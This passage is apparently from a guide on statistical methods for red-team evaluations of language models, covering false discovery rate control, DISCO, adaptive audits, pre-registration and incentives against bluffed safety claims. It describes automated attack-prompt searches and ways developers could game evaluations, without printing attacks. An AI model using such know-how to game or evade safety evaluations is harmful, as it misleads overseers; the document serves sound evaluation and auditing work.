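A search can do much worse because it can try so many prompts. If it tries 1,000 and only 20 of them improved, up to 98 false claims would pass on average, alongside at most 20 real ones. With 98 false claims and 20 real ones, the FDP would be 83%. The threshold has to account for how many prompts the search has tried and how many it reports.

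### Spending an error budget over a stream

Online FDR methods decide about each prompt as it arrives, without knowing what comes later. They treat α as a budget. Before the search starts, the team gives the prompt in position $t$ a share $w_t$ of the budget, with the shares adding up to at most 1. If the team has reported $r_{t-1}$ prompts by then, the level for the next one is

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,w_t\,(r_{t-1}+1).$$

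The LOND procedure reports the prompt if its p-value is at most the level $\alpha_t$. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) introduces e-LOND, which uses the same levels and reports the prompt if its e-value is at least $1/\alpha_t$. Each discovery raises the later levels, because one more false entry makes up a smaller share of a longer list.

Suppose α is 10% and the shares are $w_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The first prompt needs a p-value of at most 0.05 or an e-value of at least 20. The tenth needs an e-value of at least 1,100 if the team has reported none of the first nine, but only 275 if it has reported three of them.

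The proof for e-LOND resembles the one for e-BH. A false discovery at position $t$ adds at most $1/(r_{t-1}+1)$ to the FDP, because the list already has that many entries once it is on it. Its e-value is at least $1/\alpha_t$, so its contribution is at most

$$\frac{\alpha_t\,e_t}{r_{t-1}+1} = \alpha\,w_t\,e_t.$$

Under the null, $e_t$ averages at most 1, so the contributions sum to at most α on average. This holds however the e-values depend on each other, whereas LOND needs independent p-values or the PRDS condition. *Online multiple testing with e-values* shows that the FDR can come arbitrarily close to this bound. If some prompts have e-values and others only p-values, the team can convert the p-values to e-values and run e-LOND on all of them.

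These rules suit a developer who publishes each claim as soon as it is ready, because later results never change an earlier decision. For the same reason, they can miss discoveries when a search ends with a single report. With 200 equal shares and α at 10%, e-LOND requires an e-value of 2,000 for the first discovery and 50 for the fortieth. e-BH has the same thresholds for lists of one and forty, but it would apply the lower one to all forty prompts. e-LOND leaves out a prompt that had an e-value of 100 early in the search, even if the threshold later falls to 50.

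### Moving runs to promising prompts

A search with a limited number of runs should test promising prompts more than hopeless ones. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each prompt is a machine, and each new pair of runs is a pull.

*A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) gives a simple way to control the FDR in such a search. The search keeps an e-process for every prompt, and when it stops, the team applies e-BH to the current values. The guarantee holds for any exploration strategy, stopping time and dependence between prompts. With p-values and BH, the guarantee is weaker in some settings, where the FDR can exceed its target by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

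e-BH remains valid during the search because it only needs the e-value of each prompt that did not improve to average at most 1. Such a prompt's e-process changes only when the search samples it, and the expected change is never positive. The search may abandon one prompt because of another's results, provided that new outputs don't depend on earlier ones. Fresh runs also need this memoryless sampling assumption.

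In the running example, suppose the search uses the simple bet on all 200 prompts. It drops a prompt if its e-value falls to 0.5 or below, and stops sampling a prompt once its e-value reaches 100. An unchanged prompt is sampled for about 12 pairs on average, while an improved prompt that isn't dropped reaches 100 after about 32. The search would use about 6,000 outputs and find about 35 of the 40 real improvements, with fewer than one false entry on average. If every prompt got the same number of runs, e-BH would need 16,000 outputs to find about as many. The dropped prompts still count towards the 200 in e-BH's thresholds.

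### When the number of hypotheses is random

That last condition is a problem for a search that generates its own prompts. The thresholds in e-BH depend on the number of prompts tested, and nobody knows this number until the search ends. Using the final number can break the guarantee, because that number may depend on the e-values.

Suppose that no prompt improved and the search makes all-or-nothing bets. The bet on the first prompt pays 10 with probability 1/10, the bet on the second pays 20 with probability 1/20, and so on up to the tenth, which pays 100 with probability 1/100. Every bet gives a valid e-value. The search stops at its first win. If it wins on the third prompt, that prompt has an e-value of 30, which is exactly what e-BH at 10% requires to report one prompt out of three tested. The same match holds for the other prompts, so any win produces a false discovery, and the chance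 of a win among the ten prompts is 26%.

The safe solution is to choose an upper limit $\bar K$ in advance and run e-BH as if the search had tested that many hypotheses, with an e-value of zero for each unused slot. Madras and colleagues call this rule combined with bandit sampling BUW-EBH. The search can use all the data, but the required e-values rise by a factor of $\bar K/K$, where $K$ is the number of hypotheses actually tested. If the budget allows 30 hypotheses and the search tests only 10, every threshold is three times as high as for a pool of 10.

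### How DISCO works

The main contribution of Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a procedure that avoids most of this penalty. They call it DISCO, for "Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened *e*-processes". It uses the number of hypotheses actually tested, but restricts the information available to the search. Its hypotheses describe behaviour patterns in a single model.

1. A selector, which can be a language model, proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
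2. The system sends a batch of new queries to the model under test and computes a p-value from the answers.
3. It converts the p-value with the formula $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
4. If the running e-value has reached a ceiling $e_{\max}$, or the hypothesis has had $n_{\max}$ batches, the system freezes it. The selector cannot return to a frozen hypothesis.
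5. When the query budget runs out, the system applies e-BH to all the hypotheses tested, at an adjusted level $\alpha^*$.

The selector gets only the bin that each e-value falls in, out of a few bins, and not the answers or the exact e-values. With two bins, this shows only whether a hypothesis has reached the ceiling. If the ceiling is 50, e-values of 0.3 and 40 fall in the same bin.

This breaks the link that caused the problem in the all-or-nothing example. A true null's e-value can affect the rest of the search only through its bins. Given the history of its bins, its exact value is independent of everything else, including the number of hypotheses. The team can then use simulation to estimate the average size of such an e-value.

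The proof makes four assumptions. The team has to set the ceiling and the maximum number of batches in advance, and the selector must learn nothing from the answers except the bins. New outputs must be memoryless. The p-values of true nulls must follow a known distribution, typically uniform between 0 and 1. Tests on counts don't give uniform p-values by themselves, but adding a suitable random number can make them exactly uniform.

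### The bound before the run

For two bins, Madras and colleagues prove that if DISCO runs e-BH at level α, then

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha E_A + \bar K P_H.$$

$P_H$ is the probability that a true null reaches the ceiling within $n_{\max}$ batches. $E_A$ is the average e-value of a true null that has stayed below the ceiling, maximized over the number of batches. $\bar K$ is again an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, but it no longer affects e-BH's thresholds directly.

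The two terms cover two cases. If no true null reaches the ceiling, the usual e-BH argument applies, with $E_A$ in place of 1 as the average. If any true null does reach it, which happens with probability at most $\bar K P_H$, the whole list is false in the worst case, and the proof uses that as its bound.

The bound depends heavily on the settings. With α at 5%, up to 30 hypotheses, a ceiling of 50, three batches and $\kappa$ at 0.2, simulation gives $P_H = 0.0026$ and $E_A = 0.75$. The bound is 0.0375 + 0.078, or about 12%. A refined calculation lowers it to 6.8% by accounting for the budget of 30 batches, which can't give all 30 hypotheses three batches each. With a ceiling of 200 and $\kappa$ at 0.5, $P_H$ drops to 0.00006 and $E_A$ is about 1, so even the simple bound is only 5.2%.

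To guarantee a chosen α, the team subtracts the second term and divides by $E_A$:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha - \bar K P_H}{E_A}.$$

If the result is negative, the settings cannot support the guarantee, and DISCO reports nothing. $\alpha^*$ can also be higher than α because $E_A$ can be less than 1. More bins give the selector more information but can weaken the bound. In one setting with three bins, the term that replaces $E_A$ was 5.3, because a null in the highest bin below the ceiling has a large e-value by definition.

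### The bound after the run

When the search is over, the team knows how many hypotheses it tested and how many reached the ceiling, and it can calculate a bound that is often tighter. Let $K$ be the number tested and $E_A(n_h)$ the average e-value of a true null still below the ceiling after $n_h$ batches. The team computes

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h\ \text{below the ceiling}} E_A(n_h), \qquad \delta = K P_H.$$

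With probability at least 1 minus the average of $\delta$, no true null has reached the ceiling. In that case, e-BH at level $\alpha$ has an average FDP of at most $\alpha\epsilon$, so the team can run e-BH at level $\alpha/\epsilon$ to keep the average FDP at or below $\alpha$.

Suppose the search tested 15 hypotheses and six reached a ceiling of 50. With the earlier value of 0.75 for each of the other nine, $\epsilon$ is 0.45, and e-BH can run at 22% for a 10% target. A seventh hypothesis then needs an e-value of about 10 to join the list. BUW-EBH with an upper limit of 30 would require an e-value of 43.

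However, the guarantee includes this exception. In this example $\delta$ is about 4%, and in the main experiments it averaged about 3%. At that average, if the team targets 10% and does not subtract $\delta$ before setting the level, the overall FDR limit is about 13%.

### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues first tested DISCO on simulated searches where they knew which hypotheses were true. DISCO and BUW-EBH both kept the FDR within targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but the rule that reports a hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ did not. DISCO found more of the hidden patterns than BUW-EBH, although both missed most of them because the researchers had made the patterns rare.

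The researchers then ran five tasks in which language models searched for behaviours in other models. The two text tasks concerned the length of recipes in French and English, and answers without hedging words. The three image tasks concerned the colours of cats, the share of right-handed people, and reflections across a vertical axis. Each search had 400 to 900 queries. There is no official list of a model's behaviours, so they estimated the FDR from the replications described earlier, mainly by counting p-values above 0.5, where about half of the false claims should fall.

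The five methods without error control ranged from asking the model to describe its own behaviour to using an investigator agent that kept a log and used it to choose each new batch of queries. Their average FDRs were between about 0.4 and nearly 1, but individual results varied widely. On the recipe task, an adaptive red-teaming agent had an FDR of 0.83 when run by a Gemini model and 0.08 when run by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An FDR measured with one model may therefore be a poor guide to the same method's FDR with another.

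Adding e-BH to these methods controlled the FDR but eliminated 36% of the true discoveries on average. The table shows how DISCO compares at the same 10% target. A discovery counts as true if its replication p-value was at most 0.05.

| Method | True discoveries per search, text | True discoveries per search, images | Estimated FDR, text | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27% | 53% |
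| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2% | 10% |
| BUW-EBH | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1% | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 1% |
| Report at $1/\alpha$ | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1% | 1% |

DISCO found about 60% more true behaviours than BUW-EBH, and more than the investigator agent found without any error control. The simple threshold in the last row did surprisingly well, given that it has no FDR guarantee and failed in the simulations. It probably succeeded because the models often proposed true hypotheses. A search for improved prompts after a weak intervention would be closer to the simulations.

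Hiding the answers from the selector did not seem to hurt the search. Madras and colleagues also tried a version of DISCO that shows the selector the exact e-values and the answers, and uses a different form of the after-the-run bound. This version found fewer true behaviours on every task at the 10% target, though the differences on the image tasks were small compared with the uncertainty. Its bound can also become useless if one hypothesis ends just below the ceiling.

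DISCO did not lead on the reflection task, where it found about one true behaviour per search, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with e-BH. Some methods with e-BH exceeded the target FDR on individual tasks, reaching an estimated 29% in the worst case. Madras and colleagues suggest that these methods sometimes produced hypotheses too vague to test properly. They also warn that a confirmed pattern may not hold for queries written differently, which their replications would not reveal if the queries were written the same way.

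### Using DISCO to test whether a prompt improved

Madras and colleagues tested claims about one model, so a red team comparing two versions would have to adapt their method. The hypothesis becomes the null $H_i$ for a particular prompt. Each batch consists of new runs of that prompt, half on each version, and the p-value comes from comparing the two sets of labels. Madras and colleagues' agents had Fisher's test and McNemar's test available, and had to commit to a test and a null for each hypothesis before sending its first query. A red team should do the same.

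The assumption about the distribution of p-values also needs attention. A prompt that got worse belongs to the null of no improvement, but its p-values tend to be larger than an even spread would give, by an unknown amount. Madras and colleagues prove a version without this assumption for two bins:

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha + \frac{\bar K}{e_{\max}}.$$

With up to 200 prompts, the ceiling would have to be 4,000 to keep the second term at 5%, which is more cautious than necessary here. Larger p-values give smaller e-values, so a prompt that got worse is less likely to reach the ceiling than one whose p-values are evenly spread. The simulated $P_H$ is therefore still a valid upper limit, and the bound becomes $\alpha + \bar K P_H$. With a ceiling of 200, $\kappa$ at 0.5 and three batches, the second term for 200 prompts is 1.2%.

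The search itself is the hardest part to change. An attack-writing model usually improves its prompts by reading the answers, as in the system of Zhang and colleagues, but this breaks the rule that the selector sees only bins. A team that wants to keep this feature can instead use BUW-EBH with a fixed upper limit, $\bar K$, on the number of hypotheses. Every rewording then counts toward $\bar K$ as a new hypothesis and starts with an e-value of 1, so no evidence carries over from the earlier prompt. Madras and colleagues leave open how to reuse data or modify a hypothesis during the search.

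### One verdict instead of a list

Zhou and colleagues also use e-processes for adaptive testing, but they ask whether an AI system has any serious weakness. Their framework uses two opposing null hypotheses.

- The model's null states that every subgroup containing at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%, has an average score of at least $q$. Rejecting it means that some subgroup fails.
- The auditor's null states that, from some point within the first $m$ observations, the auditor will only choose subgroups that score below $q$. Rejecting it means that the system passed this particular audit.

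At each step the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws an input from it, scores the system's answer and bets. In the simplest version, the bet against the model's null multiplies the auditor's wealth by

$$\frac{P(\text{score, if the accuracy is } q-\delta)}{P(\text{score, if the accuracy is } q)},$$

where $\delta$ is a margin fixed in advance (unrelated to the $\delta$ in DISCO). If $q$ is 0.85 and the margin is 0.2, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. An auditor who has found a subgroup with 65% accuracy reaches a wealth of 20 after between 25 and 30 answers on average. More elaborate versions learn the failure rate as they go, and spread the stake over possible starting points so that losses from the auditor's early guesses matter less.

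The auditor can't usefully test the auditor's null before observation $m$, because an auditor who is about to find a weakness may look exactly like one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that any valid test before then has no more power than its error rate. From observation $m$ onwards, a second e-process grows when scores are high. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. The two nulls can't both be true, so the overall chance of a wrong rejection is at most 5%, without any correction for running two tests.

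Passing the audit is little evidence if the auditor is poor at finding failing subgroups. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites as $m$ grows, but only for an auditor who is certain to eventually find a failing subgroup if one exists.

The first experiment simulated right and wrong answers to GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. The simulated system was weak at chemistry, and the threshold was 85% accuracy. The most elaborate adaptive method detected the weakness most often. An auditor who knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty system. Those verdicts were valid because the auditors had no strategy that would find the fault, but a reader could easily mistake a pass for evidence that the system was sound.

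The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor was not given these accuracies but learned to sample the weak categories more often. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The same elaborate method again detected failure most often and with the fewest notes, apart from an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

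In this framework, the auditor carries the same wealth from one subgroup to the next. It might grow to 4 on questions about housing and then by a factor of 5 on questions about mental health. A wealth of 20 is enough to reject the claim that every subgroup is sound, but neither subgroup provides enough evidence on its own. The 5% error rate therefore applies only to the conclusion that the system fails somewhere, not to a list of the subgroups where it fails.

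A red team could use a shared wealth in the same way to test the claim that none of the prompts in a search improved. If the wealth reached 20, this would show that at least one prompt had improved, however many the search had tried, but not which one. To identify the improved prompts, the team needs a separate e-process for each. A shared test is more useful for the opposite concern, that the intervention made some category of attack more effective, because one confirmed case may be reason enough to delay a release.

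## Pre-registering the evaluation

Every procedure so far depends on choices that the red team must make before seeing results, such as the pool and error level for BH, or the ceiling and number of batches for DISCO. A reader of the report can't tell whether the team made these choices beforehand. A list that passed BH at 10% on 200 prompts looks the same whether the team started with those 200 or with 400 and dropped the ones that did worst.

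Pre-registration is a time-stamped record of the test and reporting plan, made before anyone sees the results. It lets outsiders compare the plan with the report and check that the team used the stated pool, rule and error level. The error guarantee is the same for a team that fixes its plan privately and sticks to it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains that online registries such as OSF and AsPredicted issue a time-stamped document, which the researcher can publish at once or keep private until later.

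### A plan for the 200 prompts

For the running example with 30 runs on each version, a short plan might look like this.

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Pool | The 200 prompts in an attached file, each with a code number and a theme |
| Versions | The exact old and new models, with their system prompts and filters |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, with 30 separate runs per prompt on each version, in random order during the same week |
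| Judge | One named version of a judge model, with its instructions attached. Partial answers count as harmful. The judge doesn't see which version wrote an output. |
| Human check | People label 300 random outputs from each version. If either of the judge's error rates differs by more than 10 percentage points between versions, the list carries a warning. |
| Exclusions | None. A prompt with missing runs stays in the pool with a p-value of 1. |
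| Margin | Zero, so any fall in the harmful rate counts as an improvement |
| Stopping rule | Nobody looks at the labels until all 12,000 runs are complete |
| Error procedure | Fisher's one-sided test for each prompt, then BH at 10% on all 200 |
| Report | The whole list, even if it is empty, with the counts and p-values for all 200 prompts, by a stated date |

An outsider with this plan and the 200 p-values can rerun BH in a few minutes and check that the team used the registered pool and error level and published the whole list.

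The least obvious entries matter most. If the plan didn't cover partial answers, the team could decide how to count them after seeing which rule gave the longer list of improved prompts. The last row also prevents the team from quietly abandoning an evaluation that found nothing.

### Registering a search

A team running an automated search has no list of prompts to attach to its plan, but it can register the program that will produce one. The choices can still depend on the results, as long as the plan specifies how. For DISCO, the plan would include the code, the selector's exact version and instructions, the query budget, the upper limit on hypotheses, the bins, the ceiling, the maximum number of batches and $\kappa$.

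The program then has to log every query, including those for prompts it abandoned. If the selector is a language model that samples at random, a rerun would propose different prompts, so the log needs each proposal, the information the selector had at the time, and every output and label that followed. An outsider can then use the log to recompute the e-values, confirm that the selector received only bins, and count the hypotheses. e-BH's thresholds depend on that count, so a log that left out failures would let weaker evidence pass.

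Human red-teamers can't register their hunches as a program, but they don't need to if the evaluation uses masking, or e-BH with a fixed upper limit. The guarantees of both methods hold however the red-teamers choose prompts. The plan only has to fix what the red-teamers may see, how many prompts they may test, and which rule produces the final list.

Logging can also be an alternative to a preregistered plan. The Psychonomic Society's *#PSprereg* (2019), an overview of an online debate, reports Danielle Navarro's view that open notebooks and public version control can make computational modelling more transparent than preregistration. A prompt search could provide both by writing its log to a public version-control system as it runs, if the prompts are safe to publish.

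### Before and after registration in other fields

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

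Kaplan and Irvin also looked at the other outcomes in the 25 registered trials. Twelve had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier 57%. This is better evidence about selection than the before-and-after comparison, because it comes from within the same trials.

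The fall from 57% to 8% doesn't show that registration caused it. Around 2000, the trials went from none being registered to all of them, so we can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed then. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). But routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

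For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers from the same period. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

That very large gap has several possible causes. The format limits what researchers can choose after seeing the data, and it stops journals from rejecting studies for finding nothing. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible, but not proven, that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both contribute to the gap.

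Registering a plan without the journal's commitment to publish may achieve much less. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies that were not registered reports with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but they did not have a lower share of positive results. None of these comparisons measures the FDR, since a study can fail to find an effect that is real.

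### Plans that nobody checks

A registered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked reports against plans for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard under which a trial report must give every planned outcome and explain any later change.

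Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The reports included only 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter.

These figures count departures from the plan and don't measure how many findings were false. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite is more informative about bias. Eight of its studies checked whether switching outcomes made results look better, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often lacked data for outcomes that reports left out.

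CONSORT allows changes, and Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the trial report declared it. Red teams would need the same latitude. For example, if a judge model becomes unavailable halfway through the runs, the team should choose another, give the date and reason for the change, and say whether anyone had seen results by then.

Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, which helps explain why others rarely do it. Red teams could make checking much faster by publishing the plan as a program that reads the counts and prints the list. A reader could then run the program and compare its output with the report.

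### A registered plan can still be a bad one

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, the psychologists Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject two claims in favour of pre-registration. The strong claim is that it solves statistical problems such as multiple comparisons. They argue that how much we can learn from a test depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory, and that registration does nothing to improve a poor match. The weak claim is that pre-registration prompts researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

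An earlier version of their paper was titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* quotes and answers it sentence by sentence. That version argued, among other things, that multiple comparisons are only a problem if researchers choose their comparisons more or less at random, and that a strong theory dictates which ones to make. The reply agrees that registration can't make up for a weak theory and that unregistered work can be excellent, but argues that the main purpose is to stop people from finding and testing a hypothesis on the same data. According to the reply, probably no theory in psychology leaves only one possible analysis, and even astrophysicists hide data from their analysts. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends preregistration more modestly, as harm reduction.

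For red-teaming, the reply is more convincing than the original argument. There is no theory for predicting which 40 of 200 prompts a safety intervention should fix, so the red team is searching all 200 for improvements, and the multiple comparisons problem applies in full.

However, the critics' main point also applies here, to measurement rather than theory. If the registered judge mistakes a new style of refusal for safety, or an old one for harm, the team can follow its plan perfectly and still publish a list of false improvements. In the Psychonomic Society debate, Klaus Oberauer made a related objection when he questioned why a registered analysis should take priority if it is as arbitrary as any other. One answer is to register two or three defensible judges and commit to reporting the list under each, so that readers can see how much the choice of judge matters.

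In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019) defend preregistration but concede that making decisions before an analysis takes practice. They think preregistration helps because it reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice and separates planned from unplanned work. That separation suits a safety report, since red-teamers often make their most interesting discoveries by accident. The report can include those discoveries in a separate section, marked as unplanned.

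### Machine learning and AI safety

Machine learning researchers are already supposed to use their held-out test data only once. Hofman and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because researchers can still choose the question after seeing which version of it gives good results. In their example, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least 10 re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

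They propose registering in two phases.

1. Before training any model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, any exclusions, the measure of success and the methods they will compare with.
2. After choosing a model but before testing it, they record its details, state whether they have already used the test data, and list any changes to the first plan.

Registering in two phases fits the method of confirming chosen prompts on fresh runs. The red team would register the pool and the confirmation procedure before its first look at the results, then register the final list of 58 prompts before generating the new outputs. The second registration lets the team use what it learned to choose prompts, and shows readers exactly when it stopped choosing.

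Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several wrote down options instead of decisions and needed a reminder to commit. During training, one came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three students described steps that would reuse the test data. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that a form alone won't stop everyone from going back to the test set.

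At least one major AI safety evaluation was pre-registered. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The trial found no significant benefit from language models, but it had little statistical power because few people in either group succeeded.

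The researchers registered the trial before participants began work. They registered a more detailed analysis plan after the start, but before they knew who was in which group. Readers can therefore see what changed and when:

- The first registration named a z-test, an approximation that is unreliable when successes are rare. The later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test.
- After the trial but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in the virus production task to a fifth of its original value, because the supplied materials made the original one too hard to reach.
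- They added a model that pools all five tasks only after seeing the results, and labelled it post hoc. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The change of test determined whether one result was significant at the 5% level. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, while the simplest form of the z-test would have given about 0.042. The researchers had switched tests before they could know this. Without the time-stamps, a sceptic could have accused them of choosing the test that made language models look less dangerous.

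Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the benefit in cell culture was significant (p = 0.025). An unregistered report could have presented this as its main finding. Readers can see from the registration that it was one of several secondary results, in a subgroup that the plan reserved for supporting analyses.

### Undisclosed runs and sealed prompts

A timestamp shows that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that the team had no results by then. A red team may try out its prompts in private and register the most promising ones. The p-values remain valid if the evaluation then uses new outputs from both versions, although readers should know that the registered prompts are not a random sample of attacks.

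Private rehearsals of the whole evaluation can undermine pre-registration. A developer could run the evaluation with several judges, register the one that worked, and present the old outputs as new. It could also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded, which has the same effect as repeating a confirmation until it passes. A registry could prevent this second practice by numbering each developer's plans and publishing how many still have no results.

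Publishing the plan immediately would help too, but attack prompts may be dangerous, and a developer could train a later model on them. The team can instead publish a cryptographic hash of its prompt list on the day it registers and show the list to an auditor later. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. If the auditor recomputes the hash and it matches the published one, the list hasn't changed. The team should add a random string to the file before hashing it, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at its contents. The auditor can't tell from the hash whether the team also committed to other lists.

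Hong and colleagues also had an independent statistician take the starting numbers for their random assignment from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes new random numbers. The registration specified which times to use, so nobody could know the numbers in advance or choose them afterwards. A red team could use the beacon to pick the outputs for human labelling, or to set the random seeds for its runs. Because the seeds wouldn't exist until after registration, it would be hard to pass off old outputs as new ones. An auditor could rerun a few prompts with the same seeds, although small hardware differences mean that even honest outputs won't always match.

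The most thorough check is to have an outside evaluator hold the sealed prompts and read the logs of the servers that run the model. The evaluator could then check whether anyone had tried the prompts earlier and whether the number of outputs matches the plan, but would miss runs on a copy of the model that the developer kept elsewhere.

### Making a bluff unprofitable

Checks make cheating harder, but a developer can also follow every rule and gamble on a lucky result. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem using the example of a drug company and a regulator. Only the company knows whether its drug works. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing.

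An ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial that costs $10 million. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to earn $50 million and runs the trial. An effective drug passes with probability 80%, so if there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and all of them enter trials, 56% of the approved drugs don't work. The 5% standard is therefore safe when approval is worth $100 million but nearly useless when it is worth $1 billion.

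Safety evaluations probably resemble the second market, because generating and judging 12,000 outputs costs little compared with the value of a product launch. Suppose an evaluation costs $20,000 and a successful safety claim is worth $2 million. A developer that knows its intervention does nothing would still expect to profit from trying whenever its chance of passing exceeded 1%.

Bates and colleagues propose that the regulator tie the size of the reward to the evidence. The company pays the cost $C$ and receives permission to earn up to $f(Z)$, where $Z$ is the trial's data. Bluffing doesn't pay if

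$$\mathbb{E}[f(Z)] \le C \quad\text{whenever the null is true.}$$

Dividing both sides by $C$ gives the definition of an e-value, so the rewards that deter bluffing are exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost. With a cost of $20,000, an e-value of 19 would earn a developer at most $380,000.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to experiments that the company can stop whenever it likes. If the regulator pays once at the end, the rule deters bluffing exactly when the reward divided by the cost is an e-process. If it pays in stages and can't take money back, it can promise a payment $r_j$ when the e-process first reaches a level $a_j$. By Ville's inequality, a company whose null is true reaches that level with probability at most $1/a_j$, so the rule is safe if

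$$\sum_j \frac{r_j}{a_j} \le C.$$

For the $20,000 evaluation, a regulator could pay $100,000 when the e-value reaches 10 and another $1 million when it reaches 100, since each payment costs the regulator at most $10,000 on average if the null is true. A developer that reached 100 would receive $1.1 million. With a single payment at the end, the developer could receive $2 million by stopping at 100, but it would risk losing its early gains if it continued.

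These rules assume that the developer produces the data honestly. Bates and colleagues state that their model has no hidden action that affects the outcome, so it doesn't cover a developer that deletes bad runs or trains the new version on the sealed prompts. Someone still has to compare the logs with the registered plan. The regulator also has to control the reward, which is easier with permission to sell a drug than with the good publicity from a safety report.

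## How large the improvements are and what they say about the model

A list with almost no false discoveries can still mislead readers about how much the prompts improved and how much safer the model is.

### The measured improvements are too large

The winner's curse exaggerates real improvements as well as false ones. For the earlier list of about 34 prompts, each with at least four fewer harmful outputs in ten runs, the harmful rate appears to fall by 0.50 on average, but the true average fall is 0.29. False discoveries explain only part of the gap. Among the 25 or so prompts on the list that really improved, the harmful rate appears to fall by 0.52 on average, although the true fall for each is 0.40. Their average is too high because prompts that improved just as much but had unlucky results missed the threshold.

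More runs reduce the exaggeration a lot. With 30 runs on each version and BH at 10%, the prompts on the list that really improved show an apparent drop of about 0.42. Fresh runs remove the exaggeration altogether if the team reports the new estimates for every prompt it chose, including those that fail the confirmation.

### False coverage rate intervals

Readers also need a range for each fall. The procedure for computing 90% confidence intervals produces ranges that contain the true value at least 90% of the time. If the team computes one for each of 200 prompts, about 20 will miss the true value. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) explains that the misses are concentrated among the most extreme estimates, which are the ones people select. A list of 40 large falls could therefore contain many more than four misses.

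In *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (2005), Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed limiting the false coverage rate (FCR). This is the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value, counted as zero if the team reports none. If the team selects $R$ of $m$ prompts, it builds each interval at level

$$1 - \frac{R\alpha}{m}.$$

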